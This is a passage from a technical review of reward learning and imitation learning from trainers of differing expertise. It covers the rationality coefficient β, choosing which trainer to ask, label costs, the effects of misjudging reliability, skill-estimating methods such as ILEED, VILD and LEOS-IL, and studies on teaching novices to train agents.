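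If the learner only needs the order of the options, the more reliable trainer is always the better one to ask. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where the learner also needs to know how much better one option is than another. A program recommends conferences to a student who values application papers at 8 points, benchmark papers at 5 and theory papers at 1. One conference has 80% application and 20% theory papers, for an average of 6.6 points. Another has 20% application and 80% benchmark papers, for an average of 5.6. If application papers were worth 6 points, the order of the three types would be the same, but the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the second conference would be the better choice.

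The calculation assumes that the learner knows β. Otherwise the learner can't tell whether an error means that the options are close in quality or that the trainer is careless. It also assumes that each answer is an independent draw from the formula. A person who sees the same pair twice will probably repeat the first answer, so in practice the learner needs many trainers of known reliability. Finally, it assumes that errors depend on the difference in quality between the options. If novices choose whichever option sounds more confident, their choices measure the difference in confidence instead.

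*Human irrationality* (2021) argues that departures from rational behavior can reveal more about what a person wants, if the learner models them correctly.

### Choosing whom to ask

A learner with several trainers can ask whichever one suits the question. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) study trainers who are each reliable in a different part of the task, so β depends on both the pair and the trainer. They simulated four such trainers for two control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. For each pair, the learner asked either a random trainer or the one with the highest β.

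Asking the best trainer raised the average score from 259 to 890 in walking and from 396 to 756 in balancing. The walking result is clear, but the balancing result could be luck, because there were only five runs per method and scores varied widely between runs (standard deviations of 338 and 334). The learner also used the trainers' true β values, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge would not be available with real people.

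Some pairs fell outside every trainer's specialty, for example because they combined clips from two specialties. Choosing pairs of similar clips avoids this, but it lowered the balancing score to 580, perhaps because the learner gains little from comparing similar clips. Favoring similar pairs on which the learner's reward models disagreed raised it to 794.

A trainer's errors can be informative, so the most reliable trainer is not always the best one to ask. The algorithm in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) asks the trainer whose answer is expected to bring the learner's estimate of the reward closest to the truth. For a given pair, it calculates how likely each trainer is to give either answer, how the learner would revise its estimate in response, and how far the revised estimate would be from the truth on average.

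They tested this in a simulation where 21 trainers, with β values from 0 to 4, compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they were vegan-friendly. Across 100 questions, the method learned the reward more accurately than always asking the most reliable trainer, always asking one with a β of 1, or choosing trainers at random. It tended to choose highly reliable trainers early on, to learn which features people liked, and less reliable ones later, to learn how much people liked them.

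The "less reliable" trainers in this simulation are still nearly perfect judges. Two random restaurants differ by about 30 reward points (root mean square), and a trainer with a β of 1 would almost never be wrong about a difference that large. By the information formula, the best β for that difference is about 0.08. The experiment therefore shows that perfect judges can be less informative than nearly perfect ones, which supports asking novices less strongly than it first appears to.

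Freedman and colleagues add costs and planning. At each step, their program either acts, for example by recommending a conference, or pays to ask a trainer. It decides which is worth more by searching through possible future answers and actions. In the conference task, the program could ask any of three simulated professors, with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. Asking was free but used up a day. Over 1,000 steps, the program earned more reward than methods that gathered feedback on a fixed schedule. It also did much better when it could choose the professor than when it was assigned one at random.

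Neither comparison is strong evidence for asking a less reliable trainer. The fixed-schedule methods could ask only the middle professor, who would be right about 52% of the time even when comparing papers worth 8 points and 1 point. Freedman and colleagues are right in principle that this professor's answers can reveal how much two papers differ in value, which the best professor's cannot. But estimating a difference with a standard error of one point would take about 40,000 of this professor's answers. Most of the benefit of choosing which professor to ask probably came from avoiding the two who were little better than chance.

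They also show how to estimate β, a trainer's reliability. Every trainer compares the same pair repeatedly, and P is the share of a trainer's choices that are correct. For each trainer, ln(P/(1 − P)) equals β times the pair's difference in quality. That difference is the same for everyone, so comparing these values gives the trainers' relative reliability. In simulations with true β values of 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.25. That is accurate enough to tell these two trainers apart but not to measure the β of the less reliable one.

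In language model training, trainers and questions can be chosen together. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) uses Fisher information to select pairs of answers that differ in many respects and whose winner is hard to predict. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses a similar criterion to select both conversations and trainers, and reports better reward estimates than from selecting only conversations or only trainers.

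### What labels cost

A less reliable trainer can also be worth asking if they charge less. In the table above, an answer from the trainer with β of 3 carries about twice as much information as one from the trainer with β of 1 on the clear pair, and about eight times as much on the close pair. If the more reliable trainer charges five times as much, the cheaper trainer provides more information for the money on the clear pair but not on the close pair.

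Freedman and colleagues apply this trade-off to a simulated vaccine trial, in which the "trainers" are COVID-19 tests. They estimate that a symptom survey costs $1.20 (β = 0.36), an antigen test $42 (β = 1.32), and a laboratory PCR test $62 (β = 2.54). In their model, a cough is 2.5 points better than a fever. By the information formula, an antigen result gives about twice as much information about the size of that difference as a survey does, at 35 times the price, and a PCR result gives less than either. Their program identified the best vaccine with few tests. A program that never tested earned slightly more reward during the trial, because it saved the cost of testing, but it did not identify the best vaccine.

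The price of human labels can understate the cost of usable ones. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares crowdworkers with locally recruited students at judging whether "they" refers to one person or several. Crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 examples and students $68.75. But the researchers had to discard the work of 23 of the 41 crowdworkers, which raised the crowdworkers' cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples.

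The study also reports that 100 correct labels cost less from crowdworkers ($59.82) than from students ($85.13). But 100 usable crowd labels cost $93.33, whether or not they are correct, so the $59.82 figure must use the price before exclusions. A buyer who discards inattentive workers would therefore pay less for correct labels from the students.

In interviews for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), practitioners who commission labels regarded experts as the gold standard, but seven said that cost, time or similar constraints kept them from using experts regularly. Two mentioned the problem of crowdworkers using language models without permission. This could undermine voting as well as individual labels, because workers who consult the same model are likely to make the same mistakes.

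Speed and cost matter too. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), where the task was to mark what a review praises or criticizes, crowdworkers finished each study within two days, and three people's labels on one example cost £0.41. Students took several weeks and received course credit. Experts spent several hours refining existing labels, and the paper describes expert labeling from scratch as too expensive to scale up. It estimates that a language model run on the researchers' own hardware would cost at most a quarter of a cent per example.

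Buying more cheap labels may not help once they are plentiful. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to train reward models, each human preference label cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. Adding 12 million preference pairs without quality control to a small starting set barely improved the reward model, while adding carefully selected and checked pairs improved it steadily. Fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the researchers, did the human labeling over about nine months, and AI extended their work. The result suggests that careful labeling matters more than volume, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the annotators' expertise and how much from the checking process.

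### Sending only the hard items to experts

A developer can save money by using cheap labels for easy items and paying experts for the rest. *CrowdAgent* (2025) has machines label most items and reserves human experts for critical or ambiguous ones. It reports matching the accuracy of fully manual labeling at substantially lower cost. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) sets an uncertainty threshold, keeping the cheap label when uncertainty is below the threshold and paying an expert when it is above. Its method also learns which of several cheap sources to use for each item to minimize the total expected cost.

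The savings depend on whether the cheap labeler's confidence predicts its errors. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested this with an AI model on 18 tasks. The target was at least 85% accuracy for labels with at least 90% confidence. On the median task, these labels covered 38% of items and were 81.5% accurate. On a task about empathy, the model was at least 90% confident about 78% of the items but labeled only 38% of those correctly.

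Agreement among novices can mislead in the same way. Suppose three novices judge each pair, and a perfect expert settles every pair on which they disagree. If each novice is right 70% of the time and they err independently, the expert sees 63% of the pairs and the final labels are 97.3% accurate. If all three instead misjudge the same fifth of the pairs, as in the earlier example, they agree on those pairs and the expert never sees them. The expert then sees only 26% of the pairs, and the final labels are 79.8% accurate.

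To catch such errors, the developer can also send the expert a random sample of the pairs on which the novices agree. In this example, the expert would find the novices wrong on about 27 of every 100.

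## What is lost when the learner assumes the wrong level of expertise?

Many learning methods need an estimate of the trainer's reliability, and a developer who hasn't measured it has to guess. The learner will give too little weight to an expert's labels if the guess is too low, and too much weight to a novice's mistakes if it is too high.

### One calculation for both errors

Suppose a learner has to decide which of two answers is better. It starts at even odds and collects labels until it is at least 95% sure, which means odds of at least 19 to 1. If it knows that its trainer is right 95% of the time, one label is enough. If it assumes that the same trainer is right only 70% of the time, it gives each label odds of 7 to 3. The odds from independent labels multiply, so three agreeing labels bring it to 12.7 to 1 and four to 29.6 to 1, which means it needs four agreeing labels when one should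 have been enough.

Now suppose the learner assumes that a trainer is right 95% of the time, but the trainer is right only 70% of the time. The learner stops after one label, 95% sure of an answer that has a 30% chance of being wrong. The table gives all four combinations of assumed and actual reliability, assuming that all labels come from equally reliable trainers and that errors are independent.

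| Trainer is right | Learner assumes | Average labels per item | Learner's final confidence | Share of answers actually right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 95% | 70% | 4.4 | 97% | over 99.99% |
| 70% | 70% | 9.3 | 97% | 97% |
| 70% | 95% | 1 | 95% | 70% |

Underrating the expert more than quadruples the cost of labeling, although the extra labels make the answers more accurate. Overrating the novice keeps that cost low but leaves six times as many errors as the learner predicts.

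The wrong assumption does no harm if the developer buys exactly three labels per item from equally reliable trainers, because the learner picks the majority answer whatever reliability above 50% it assumes. But the assumption matters if the learner starts with strong evidence for one answer. Suppose the odds from earlier evidence are 10 to 1 against answer A, and then the expert picks A. The chance that A is better should rise to 66%, but a learner that assumes 70% reliability raises it only to 19% and still chooses the other answer.

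It also matters when trainers differ, because a learner that assumes the same reliability for everyone lets two novices outvote an expert.

### A wrong β in a reward model

For preference labels, the corresponding mistake is a wrong rationality coefficient β. Because β multiplies the difference in quality, a learner that assumes a β of 1 for a trainer with a β of 3 will fit rewards three times too large, given enough labels. Tripling every reward doesn't change which behavior earns the most, so an agent that only maximizes reward learns the same behavior.

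Developers of language models usually also subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and then the size of the rewards matters. If λ is the weight of the penalty, the best model under this combined objective satisfies

odds of A over B after training = odds before training × exp((r_A − r_B)/λ).

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, A is better by 1 point and λ is 1. With rewards of the right size, the trained model prefers A 73% of the time. If the learner assumes a β of 1 for a trainer with a β of 3, the rewards are three times too large and the figure is 95%. If it assumes a β of 3 for a trainer with a β of 1, the rewards are a third of their proper size and the figure is 58%. Underrating an expert is therefore incautious, because it moves the model further from where it started. A developer who tries several values of λ and keeps the one with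 the best results will correct for the wrong β without knowing it.

If a learner assumes the same β for trainers of different reliability, no value of λ can correct the error. Suppose an expert with a β of 3 compares two answers that differ by 1 point, and a novice with a β of 0.5 compares two others that differ by 2 points. The expert picks the better answer 95% of the time and the novice 73%. A reward model that assumes a β of 1 for both will estimate the differences as 3 points and 1 point, so it treats the smaller difference as the larger one.

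### Why overestimating does more damage

Ghosal and colleagues studied a case where the learner knew the overall size of the rewards in advance, so it could not compensate for a wrong β by rescaling them. An agent crossed a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colors, each with a reward value the learner did not know. Simulated trainers gave five demonstrations, five comparisons of two routes, or five signals to stop a planned route partway. The learner assumed the usual β of 1, a β fitted by calibration, or the true β.

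When the simulated trainer was much less reliable than a β of 1 implies, the usual assumption that β is 1 led to poor results, while using a fitted β worked about as well as using the true one. When the trainer was more reliable than a β of 1 implies, the usual assumption reduced performance only slightly.

This asymmetry arises because a perfect trainer's choices fit the true reward at least as well as any other reward, whatever β the learner assumes, so a low guess only makes the learner less sure. But when a trainer makes a mistake, the probability the learner assigns to that mistake under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. If two options differ by 1 point, a trainer picks the worse one 27% of the time when β is 1 and about once in 22,000 choices when β is 10. A learner that assumes a β of 10 will therefore treat one mistake as nearly conclusive evidence against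 the true reward.

Ghosal and colleagues advise setting β too low rather than too high when a good estimate is unavailable. Their main measure was regret, the share of the achievable reward that the agent loses by following the reward it inferred, which is 0 for an agent that knows the true reward and 1 for one that does no better than acting at random. However, a β that was too low did increase the error in the inferred color values. The advice is therefore safer for an agent that only has to find the best route than for one that has to know how much each option is worth.

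Fitting β can help even when trainers' errors don't follow the formula. In one simulation, trainers undervalued later rewards and gave too much weight to the most intense moment of a route. Regret was 0.37 with β set to 1, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 when the learner knew the exact biases. The standard errors were around 0.1, so the benefit of fitting is likely but not certain. Fitting did not help with trainers who were too optimistic about what would happen next, and the best β for these trainers varied more from one reward to another.

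Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards. The demonstration controls were deliberately difficult, because the agent took six steps a second and kept sliding if the person pressed nothing. For each reward, the researchers fitted β on the other four. This improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not significantly from comparisons (p = 0.34), where people made few errors. The benefit was clearest when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). The tests appear to treat 35 trials from seven people as independent, so the p-values overstate the strength of the evidence. The study did not divide people by expertise, and the awkward controls probably caused many of the demonstration errors.

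Underestimating β can be harmful when the learner uses it to decide what kind of feedback to request. In one simulation, comparisons were very reliable (β = 10) and demonstrations were nearly random (β = 0.1). A learner that assumed a β of 1 for both chose its questions badly. Even when β was the same for every kind of feedback, demonstrations were the most informative at high values, while comparisons were more informative at low ones. An unreliable demonstrator can take many routes that reveal little, whereas a comparison can offer two routes chosen to be informative. This suggests asking experts to demonstrate and novices to compare, but the study did not test that on people.

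### Safeguards that can cost an expert something

A designer can also limit the harm from flawed feedback without estimating the trainer's reliability. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tried this in Mountain Car, where the agent received a reward of −1 for every time step until the car reached the hilltop. They took two of the 19 models that TAMER had learned from different trainers, one with about average results and one with the best. They tested eight ways of combining each model with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm over 500 attempts at the hill.

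The most effective method picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + w × H(s, a),

where Q is the algorithm's own estimate of future reward, H is the trainer's predicted signal, and the weight w shrinks by 2% after every attempt. The trainer's influence halves about every 34 attempts. The next best method lets the trainer's model choose the action outright, with a probability that starts at 100% and fades at the same rate. The methods that altered the algorithm's own model at the outset, for example by adding the trainer's predicted signal as an extra input, did worse.

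With the average trainer's model, several combinations earned more total reward than either the trainer's model or the algorithm alone. With the best trainer's model, only the two methods described above earned more over the 500 attempts than an agent that just followed the trainer's model. Several of the others performed better than that agent by the end, so they must have earned less earlier, while the algorithm was still learning. Adding the algorithm as a safeguard can therefore raise total reward with an average trainer and lower it with an excellent one. Knox and Stone faded out both trainers' models at the same rate, so it is unknown whether relying on the better model for longer would have prevented the loss. "Best" here refers to the trainer's results, not to their training or background.

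Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, designed a safeguard for novices' numeric ratings. Ninety crowdworkers watched 200 short clips of a robot arm reaching for a button, with the last 100 clips repeating the first 100. Half rated each clip "good" or "bad," and the other half rated it from 0 to 10. Those using "good" or "bad" gave the same answer to both showings 76.3% of the time. Those using the 0-to-10 scale gave exactly the same number only 25.2% of the time, but were within two points 77.7% of the time.

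A learner can misread raw ratings because people use the scale differently. Suppose a harsh rater gives 2 to bad moves and 5 to good ones. Subtracting the midpoint of 5 turns these ratings into −3 and 0, so the praise disappears. The STEADY method sorts each person's ratings into an approving group and a disapproving group. It puts each new rating into whichever group leaves the two further apart, then gives it a weight based on its position within the groups. The harsh rater's 5s can then count as praise.

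Yu and colleagues trained one TAMER agent on each person's feedback and ran it ten times on the real robot. Scores could range from −50 to 14. Agents trained on numeric ratings with STEADY averaged 5.12 points more than agents trained on the raw ratings, and 4.22 more than agents trained on the other group's "good" and "bad" labels.

No agent learned from an expert's ratings. Three robot experts took part in a pilot, but only to check whether people would notice that the clips repeated. STEADY could mishandle an expert's careful ratings because, for the first 20, it counts everything at or below the person's average as disapproval. If an expert watches a competent robot and rates 20 sound moves from 8 to 10, STEADY will turn many of those ratings into punishments, whereas subtracting 5 from each would keep them all as praise. It could mishandle a novice's generous ratings in the same way.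 The problem may not have shown up in this experiment because half of the robot's attempts failed, which gave people much to disapprove of.

### Estimating expertise from the data

A learner can estimate a trainer's expertise during learning rather than guess it, much as I-SABL infers what a trainer's silence means. For evaluative feedback, methods for this build on Advise, which Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues introduced in *Policy Shaping*. Advise applies the odds calculation to approval and disapproval of actions, as in the Pac-Man experiment that treated every judgment as 70% likely to be right. It needs that percentage in advance, but Yamagata (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, extended it to estimate the reliability of each of several trainers, some of whom may be adversarial. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement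 Learning* (2025) describes a method that updates these estimates as feedback arrives and requests more where it should be most informative.

Demonstrations are harder because two people may never face the same situation, so the learner cannot simply count how often they agree. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, proposed a method called ILEED, which models each demonstrator as following a good policy part of the time and acting at random otherwise. With a fixed number of possible actions, the chance that demonstrator i takes action a in situation s is

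ρ × π(a | s) + (1 − ρ)/(number of actions),

where π is the good policy and ρ is the demonstrator's skill in that situation, between 0 and 1. ILEED represents each situation as a list of the skills it calls for and each demonstrator as a list of strengths, and computes ρ from how well the two lists match.

Training starts with rough guesses for the policy and both kinds of list. ILEED calculates the probability of every recorded action, adjusts all three to make the recorded actions more probable, and repeats. After training, the agent uses only the policy π. The process also teaches ILEED how much weight to give each person's actions. Suppose there are four actions and the good policy always takes the same one. A demonstrator with a ρ of 0.9 takes it 92.5% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time, so one demonstration favors the chosen action over any other by 37 to 1. For a demonstrator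 with a ρ of 0.1, the odds are only 1.4 to 1.

ILEED outperformed competing methods in 21 of 23 settings. In a small grid world with moving obstacles, one simulated demonstrator acted well 99% of the time and nine acted well 1% of the time. ILEED averaged 0.91 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.18 for plain behavioral cloning. When all ten demonstrators acted well 99% of the time, ILEED still led by 0.94 to 0.63. Those demonstrators did not differ in skill, so part of ILEED's advantage must come from something else, perhaps its model's ability to treat a stray action as noise.

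Differences in a demonstrator's skill from one situation to another mattered in only one of the experiments. It put three tasks in a row, and each of three simulated demonstrators had mastered a different one. When each demonstrator followed the good policy only 10% of the time on its two weaker tasks, the best demonstrator averaged 0.58 and ILEED averaged 0.80. When all three were expert at every task, the demonstrators averaged 0.94 and ILEED averaged slightly less, at 0.89.

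Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues (2019), in *VILD*, assume instead that every demonstrator aims for the right action but misses by some amount. For each person, the method estimates how widely the executed actions scatter around the intended ones. It then repeats five steps:

1. The agent practices the task in a simulator.
2. The method estimates the intended action behind each recorded one, staying closer to the recording if the demonstrator seems precise.
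3. It updates the estimate of each demonstrator's scatter.
4. It adjusts a reward function so that the intended actions score higher than the agent's.
5. The agent trains on that reward by reinforcement learning.

VILD has an optional refinement that draws more often on the demonstrators who seem most precise. With ten simulated demonstrators on a running task, VILD scored 4,559 with the refinement and 1,848 without it, while the best competing method scored 1,244. When the scatter in the demonstrators' errors varied over time and with the size of the movement, which VILD's model does not allow for, VILD scored 4,394 with the refinement and 1,159 without it, while the best competing method scored 2,664. Without the refinement, the wrong model of errors made VILD worse than a method that didn't estimate skill. VILD ranked the demonstrators accurately, but its skill estimates were less exact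 for the least skilled.

*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest method, LEOS-IL, which treats each recorded action as coming either from a good policy or from a weaker one that all the demonstrators share. Each demonstrator's expertise, α, is the share of their actions that come from the good policy. LEOS-IL learns to score actions by predicting who supplied them. Suppose two people recorded equally many actions, one with an α of 0.9 and the other with an α of 0.1. There is a 90% chance that a good action came from the first person, but only a 10% chance that a weak action did, so an action's likely source indicates its quality. If both people had the same α, the source would not help distinguish good actions from weak ones.

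LEOS-IL starts from random values of α and trains the scorer. It then recalculates each person's α as the share of their actions that score above 50%, and repeats both steps. If the values end up almost identical, it starts again. An expert then checks a few of the scores, because the method can't determine which of the two policies is the good one. Five checks were enough in the main tests, and one worked about as well. The agent then trains with the scores as its reward while the method keeps refining the scorer.

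One test used six simulated demonstrators, each with only 5% to 15% good actions. On a task with a four-legged robot, LEOS-IL scored 5,932, ILEED 1,377 and plain cloning 1,473. A method that received only the good actions scored 5,542. ILEED was at a disadvantage because it learned without practice, but the other methods that practiced also scored below 1,500.

During practice, LEOS-IL treats a fixed share of the recorded actions as good. For these results, Pan and colleagues set that share to the true average of 10%, which a developer would rarely know. Overestimating the trainers again hurt the learner's score far more than underestimating them. With a share of 5%, the score hardly changed (5,888), but with 20% it fell to 1,757.

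### Skill or style?

These methods all estimate skill indirectly. Each starts from an assumption about what weaker demonstrators do differently, and measures how well each person's recordings fit that assumption.

Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right. Four demonstrators always go left and a fifth always goes right. Under ILEED's model, these recordings are most probable if the policy always goes left, the first four demonstrators have a skill of 1, and the fifth has a skill of 0, which means acting at random. That rating is wrong if both sides are equally good, because the fifth demonstrator is then as competent as the others. It is also wrong if going left is a mistake that novices make, because the fifth is then the only expert. The recordings are identical in both cases, so a method that uses only the record of who did what cannot distinguish them.

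If the four novices instead act at random, going left half the time and right half the time, the only consistent pattern comes from the fifth person, who gets a skill of 1. This is why ILEED could find one good demonstrator among ten. It can work even when a large majority of demonstrators are novices, as long as the novices don't share a bad habit.

VILD assumes a single right action for each situation, so a competent person with an unusual style would look imprecise. Tangkaratt and colleagues distinguish demonstrations that differ in quality from those that are equally good but differ in behavior, and VILD addresses only differences in quality. It also assumes that errors scatter evenly around the right action, so it cannot represent a novice who always grips the cup too low.

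LEOS-IL can represent a shared bad habit, since the weaker policy may be as consistent as the good one. In its tests, the simulated demonstrators' weak actions came from a half-trained version of the program that supplied the good ones. But the method separates actions by whatever distinguishes the demonstrators from one another. If people differ more in style than in skill, it could sort their actions by style. The expert's check might not catch this, because the expert picks which of two groups of actions is the good one, and there is no right choice if both are good.

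Even when people differ only in skill, the learner may not be able to tell from the data how skilled they are. Suppose people can go left or right, and everyone goes left 80% of the time. These data fit a good policy that goes left 80% of the time if everyone has a skill of 1, but they fit one that always goes left equally well if everyone has a skill of 0.6, since 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8. Beliaev and colleagues prove that ILEED can recover the correct policy if it knows which skills each situation calls for and the situations overlap enough in these skills. In practice, it has to learn which skills matter in each situation from the same recordings.

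### Real novices and simulated ones

The methods in this section have very different kinds of evidence behind them.

| Method | Source of the feedback or demonstrations | Real people of different skill? |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted β | Simulated trainers, and seven people | No, expertise not compared |
| TAMER with environmental reward | Two real trainers out of 19 | Yes, but "best" and "average" by results |
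| STEADY | 90 non-expert crowdworkers | No, novices only |
| ILEED, grid worlds | Programs with random actions mixed in | No |
| ILEED, robot arm | Six robomimic operators at three skill levels | Yes |
| ILEED, chess | Online players rated from 1,000 to 2,000 | Yes |
| VILD | A program with noise added to its actions | No |
| LEOS-IL | A mixture of a finished and a half-trained program | No |

The chess experiment shows that ILEED can rank groups of real people by skill. Beliaev and colleagues divided players into five groups by rating and gave ILEED their moves in endgames with only kings and pawns, without telling it which groups were stronger. Its skill estimates rose with each group's rating, from 0.9207 for the weakest to 0.9329 for the strongest, although the top two groups differed by only 0.0001. Each group pooled the games of many players, so the experiment does not show that ILEED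 could rank individuals from a few games each.

The robomimic recordings can be used to test whether estimating skill produces a better robot. The table compares the success rates of ILEED and ordinary cloning with memory on the Square task.

| Demonstrators | Number of demonstrations | Cloning with memory | ILEED | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 100 | 39.3% | 46.7% | 7.4 points |
| Okay | 100 | 45.3% | 53.3% | 8.0 points |
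| Better | 100 | 66.0% | 72.7% | 6.7 points |
| Worse and okay | 200 | 55.3% | 59.3% | 4.0 points |
| Worse and better | 200 | 73.3% | 77.3% | 4.0 points |
| Okay and better | 200 | 74.0% | 77.3% | 3.3 points |
| All six people | 300 | 78.0% | 78.0% | None |

ILEED helped least with data from all six people and most with data from two people of similar skill, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it helped by telling skilled people from unskilled ones. The gains follow the amount of data more closely than the range of skill, so ILEED may mainly have made better use of small datasets. The results are averages of three training runs that often differed by several points, so any single row is uncertain. The effect of novice data on robomimic also depends heavily on the learner, so another learner might have gained more from estimating skill.

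Simulated novices are easier for these methods to handle than real ones, partly because the researchers often generated the errors from the same kind of model the method assumes. ILEED's simulated demonstrators made mistakes by acting at random, which is how ILEED models mistakes. For LEOS-IL, the researchers built each dataset by mixing individual actions from two programs, so no demonstrator had to deal with the consequences of its own mistake. A person who fumbles a cup has to pick it up again, so the next several seconds of the recording are unusual too. Real novices also pause, retry and oscillate, and each may have several bad habits that others don't share.

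The same doubt applies to Advise, because its tests in Griffith (2013) used a simulated teacher that gave infrequent and inconsistent feedback. Such tests show that a method can cope with a known amount of noise, but not that it would recognize a real expert among real novices. In the simulations, ILEED, VILD and LEOS-IL sometimes scored several times as high as competing methods, but on the recordings of six real people the gain was at most eight percentage points.

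## Can novices be taught or helped to train agents as experts do?

Novices often train an agent badly because they don't know how it learns, and a short explanation can correct some of their mistakes. Other kinds of help change the display, the controls or the question the trainer is asked, rather than what the trainer knows. Trainers can like either kind of help even when it doesn't improve the agent, so the best test is how well the agent performs afterwards.

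### Teaching people how to teach

In *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2014) wrote step-by-step teaching instructions based on the shortest possible lesson for a particular learner. Online workers taught a program to recognize a type of cartoon face, such as an angry one. In the larger version of the task, faces had 16 features with two possible values each, and only the brows and the mouth determined whether a face was angry. The program kept every rule that fitted the examples so far and classified a new face only if all those rules agreed.

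Four examples are enough to teach this concept:

1. Show an angry face.
2. Change all 14 features that don't matter and show the result, which is still an angry face. The program can now rule out all 14.
3. Change only the brows and show the result as a face that is not angry, which proves that the brows matter.
4. Restore the brows, change the mouth and show that face too.

Many people who were given no instructions changed one feature at a time. This would suit a human pupil, who might lose track of 14 changes at once, but this program would need 17 examples instead of four.

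Eighty people received instructions and 80 did not. After the number of examples needed for the shortest complete lesson, the program classified 82% of faces correctly with instructed teachers and 39% with the others. By the end, 41 instructed teachers had taught the concept completely, compared with 17 of the others. Fifty-seven instructed teachers said they had no trouble following the instructions, but only 17 gave a perfect lesson, so at least 40 strayed from the steps without reporting a problem. Those who reported trouble mostly struggled to remember which features they had already changed, and an interface that stored earlier examples could help.

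Cakmak and Thomaz also tried general advice to show varied angry faces along with faces that are almost angry. It worked better than no guidance but less well than the steps. With a program that learned to recognize polar bears in photographs, similar advice improved accuracy after five examples, but both groups' programs were nearly perfect by the end. With one that learned mouse gestures, the advantage lasted. In two earlier experiments with a real robot, which Cakmak and Thomaz describe in *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, people also taught much faster with the optimal strategy.

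Task expertise hardly mattered in the face experiment, because the researchers told everyone the rule and the interface labeled each face automatically. The instructions taught people only about the learner, so they would have to change for a different kind of learner.

Novices may not keep teaching well once the guidance stops. In *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills*, novices chose two points on a pendulum's path for a robot to learn from. With guidance, they saw a score for their choice and could change the points as often as they liked. Their demonstrations and the robot's performance improved, but little of the improvement in teaching remained without the score. Perhaps they adjusted the points until the score rose without learning why it did.

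The novices whom Zhu and colleagues guided kept more of what they learned. In a simulation, their mean error was 51% lower after the guidance ended than before it began. It also fell by 50% on a skill the guidance had not covered, while an unguided group did not improve on that skill. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) also reports that trained people taught better on tasks the training had not covered, and that robots' learning improved most on long tasks.

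Moorman, Gopalan and colleagues at Georgia Tech tested whether people could carry teaching skills between quite different jobs in *Investigating the Impact of Experience on a User's Ability*. They had 28 people guide a robot arm by hand through packing boxes, setting a table, mixing soil and dispensing medicine, in an order that varied between participants. After each job, participants watched a video of an expert dividing the same job into reusable parts. For example, a robot that learns going to an egg carton and picking up an egg as separate skills can cope when someone moves the carton. The session took three hours.

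Participants taught faster on their second, third and fourth jobs than on their first, and their demonstrations scored higher for reusable parts, regardless of the order of the jobs. That score did not differ significantly among the last three jobs, so most of the measurable gain came after one job and one video. People with more experience of teaching humans recorded fewer parts but did not score significantly higher, so their teaching expertise did not clearly transfer to robots.

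Everyone both practiced and watched the videos, so the experiment can't show how much the expert's advice added to practice. Moorman and colleagues also scored the demonstrations without training a robot on them, so we don't know how much the robot's performance would improve, if at all. They took the scoring method from earlier work that had tested it on a real robot.

Instructions without guidance on how to do the task may not help. In *On the Ability to Provide Demonstrations on a UAS*, Scott, Peng and colleagues told some of 90 untrained drone pilots that the drone was expensive research equipment and others that it was a toy. The two groups flew an obstacle course equally fast and made about the same number of errors, though nobody trained an agent on these flights.

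### Showing trainers how the agent is doing

Li, Whiteson and colleagues, in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, added a bar graph to the screen while 51 people trained Tetris agents with TAMER, which learns to predict the trainer's approval. One version showed how many lines the agent had cleared in each game. The other showed how uncertain the agent was about each placement, calculated as

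U = 0.55d₁ + 0.30d₂ + 0.15d₃,

where d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the distances from the current board to the three most similar boards that had received feedback. Participants could train their agents as often as they liked for a week.

| Display | Trainers | Button presses, compared with no display | Lines cleared per game by the final agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | – | 927 |
| Performance | 16 | 1.7 times more | 1,242 |
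| Uncertainty | 19 | 3.9 times more | 645 |

Showing trainers the agent's performance or its uncertainty significantly increased the amount of feedback they gave. Li and colleagues conclude that only the performance display improved the agents, but agents trained with either display did not differ significantly from those trained without one (p = 0.27 for performance and p = 0.24 for uncertainty). People with the performance display also trained for many more time steps, so any real improvement might come from longer training.

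A weakness of the uncertainty display was that any feedback on a board, even wrong feedback, lowered the agent's uncertainty about similar boards. A trainer could therefore shrink the display's bars by pressing either button at random.

To test this explanation, Li and colleagues took the feedback from people who had no display and added random presses after placements that had received none. When they did this 25% of the time, the final agents performed about as badly as those trained with the uncertainty display. The match was poorer during training, since after the first 400 placements a rate of 50% fitted the recorded uncertainty better. Careless feedback is therefore a possible explanation for the result, but the simulation does not confirm it.

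Among trainers who saw the uncertainty display, those who described themselves as more empathetic trained worse agents (a correlation of −0.73, p = 0.004). They may have tried harder to relieve the agent's apparent doubt. The researchers calculated 24 correlations, but a p-value this low would be unusual even among that many. They did not compare trainers by technical background, so the experiment does not show whether either display helps novices more than experts.

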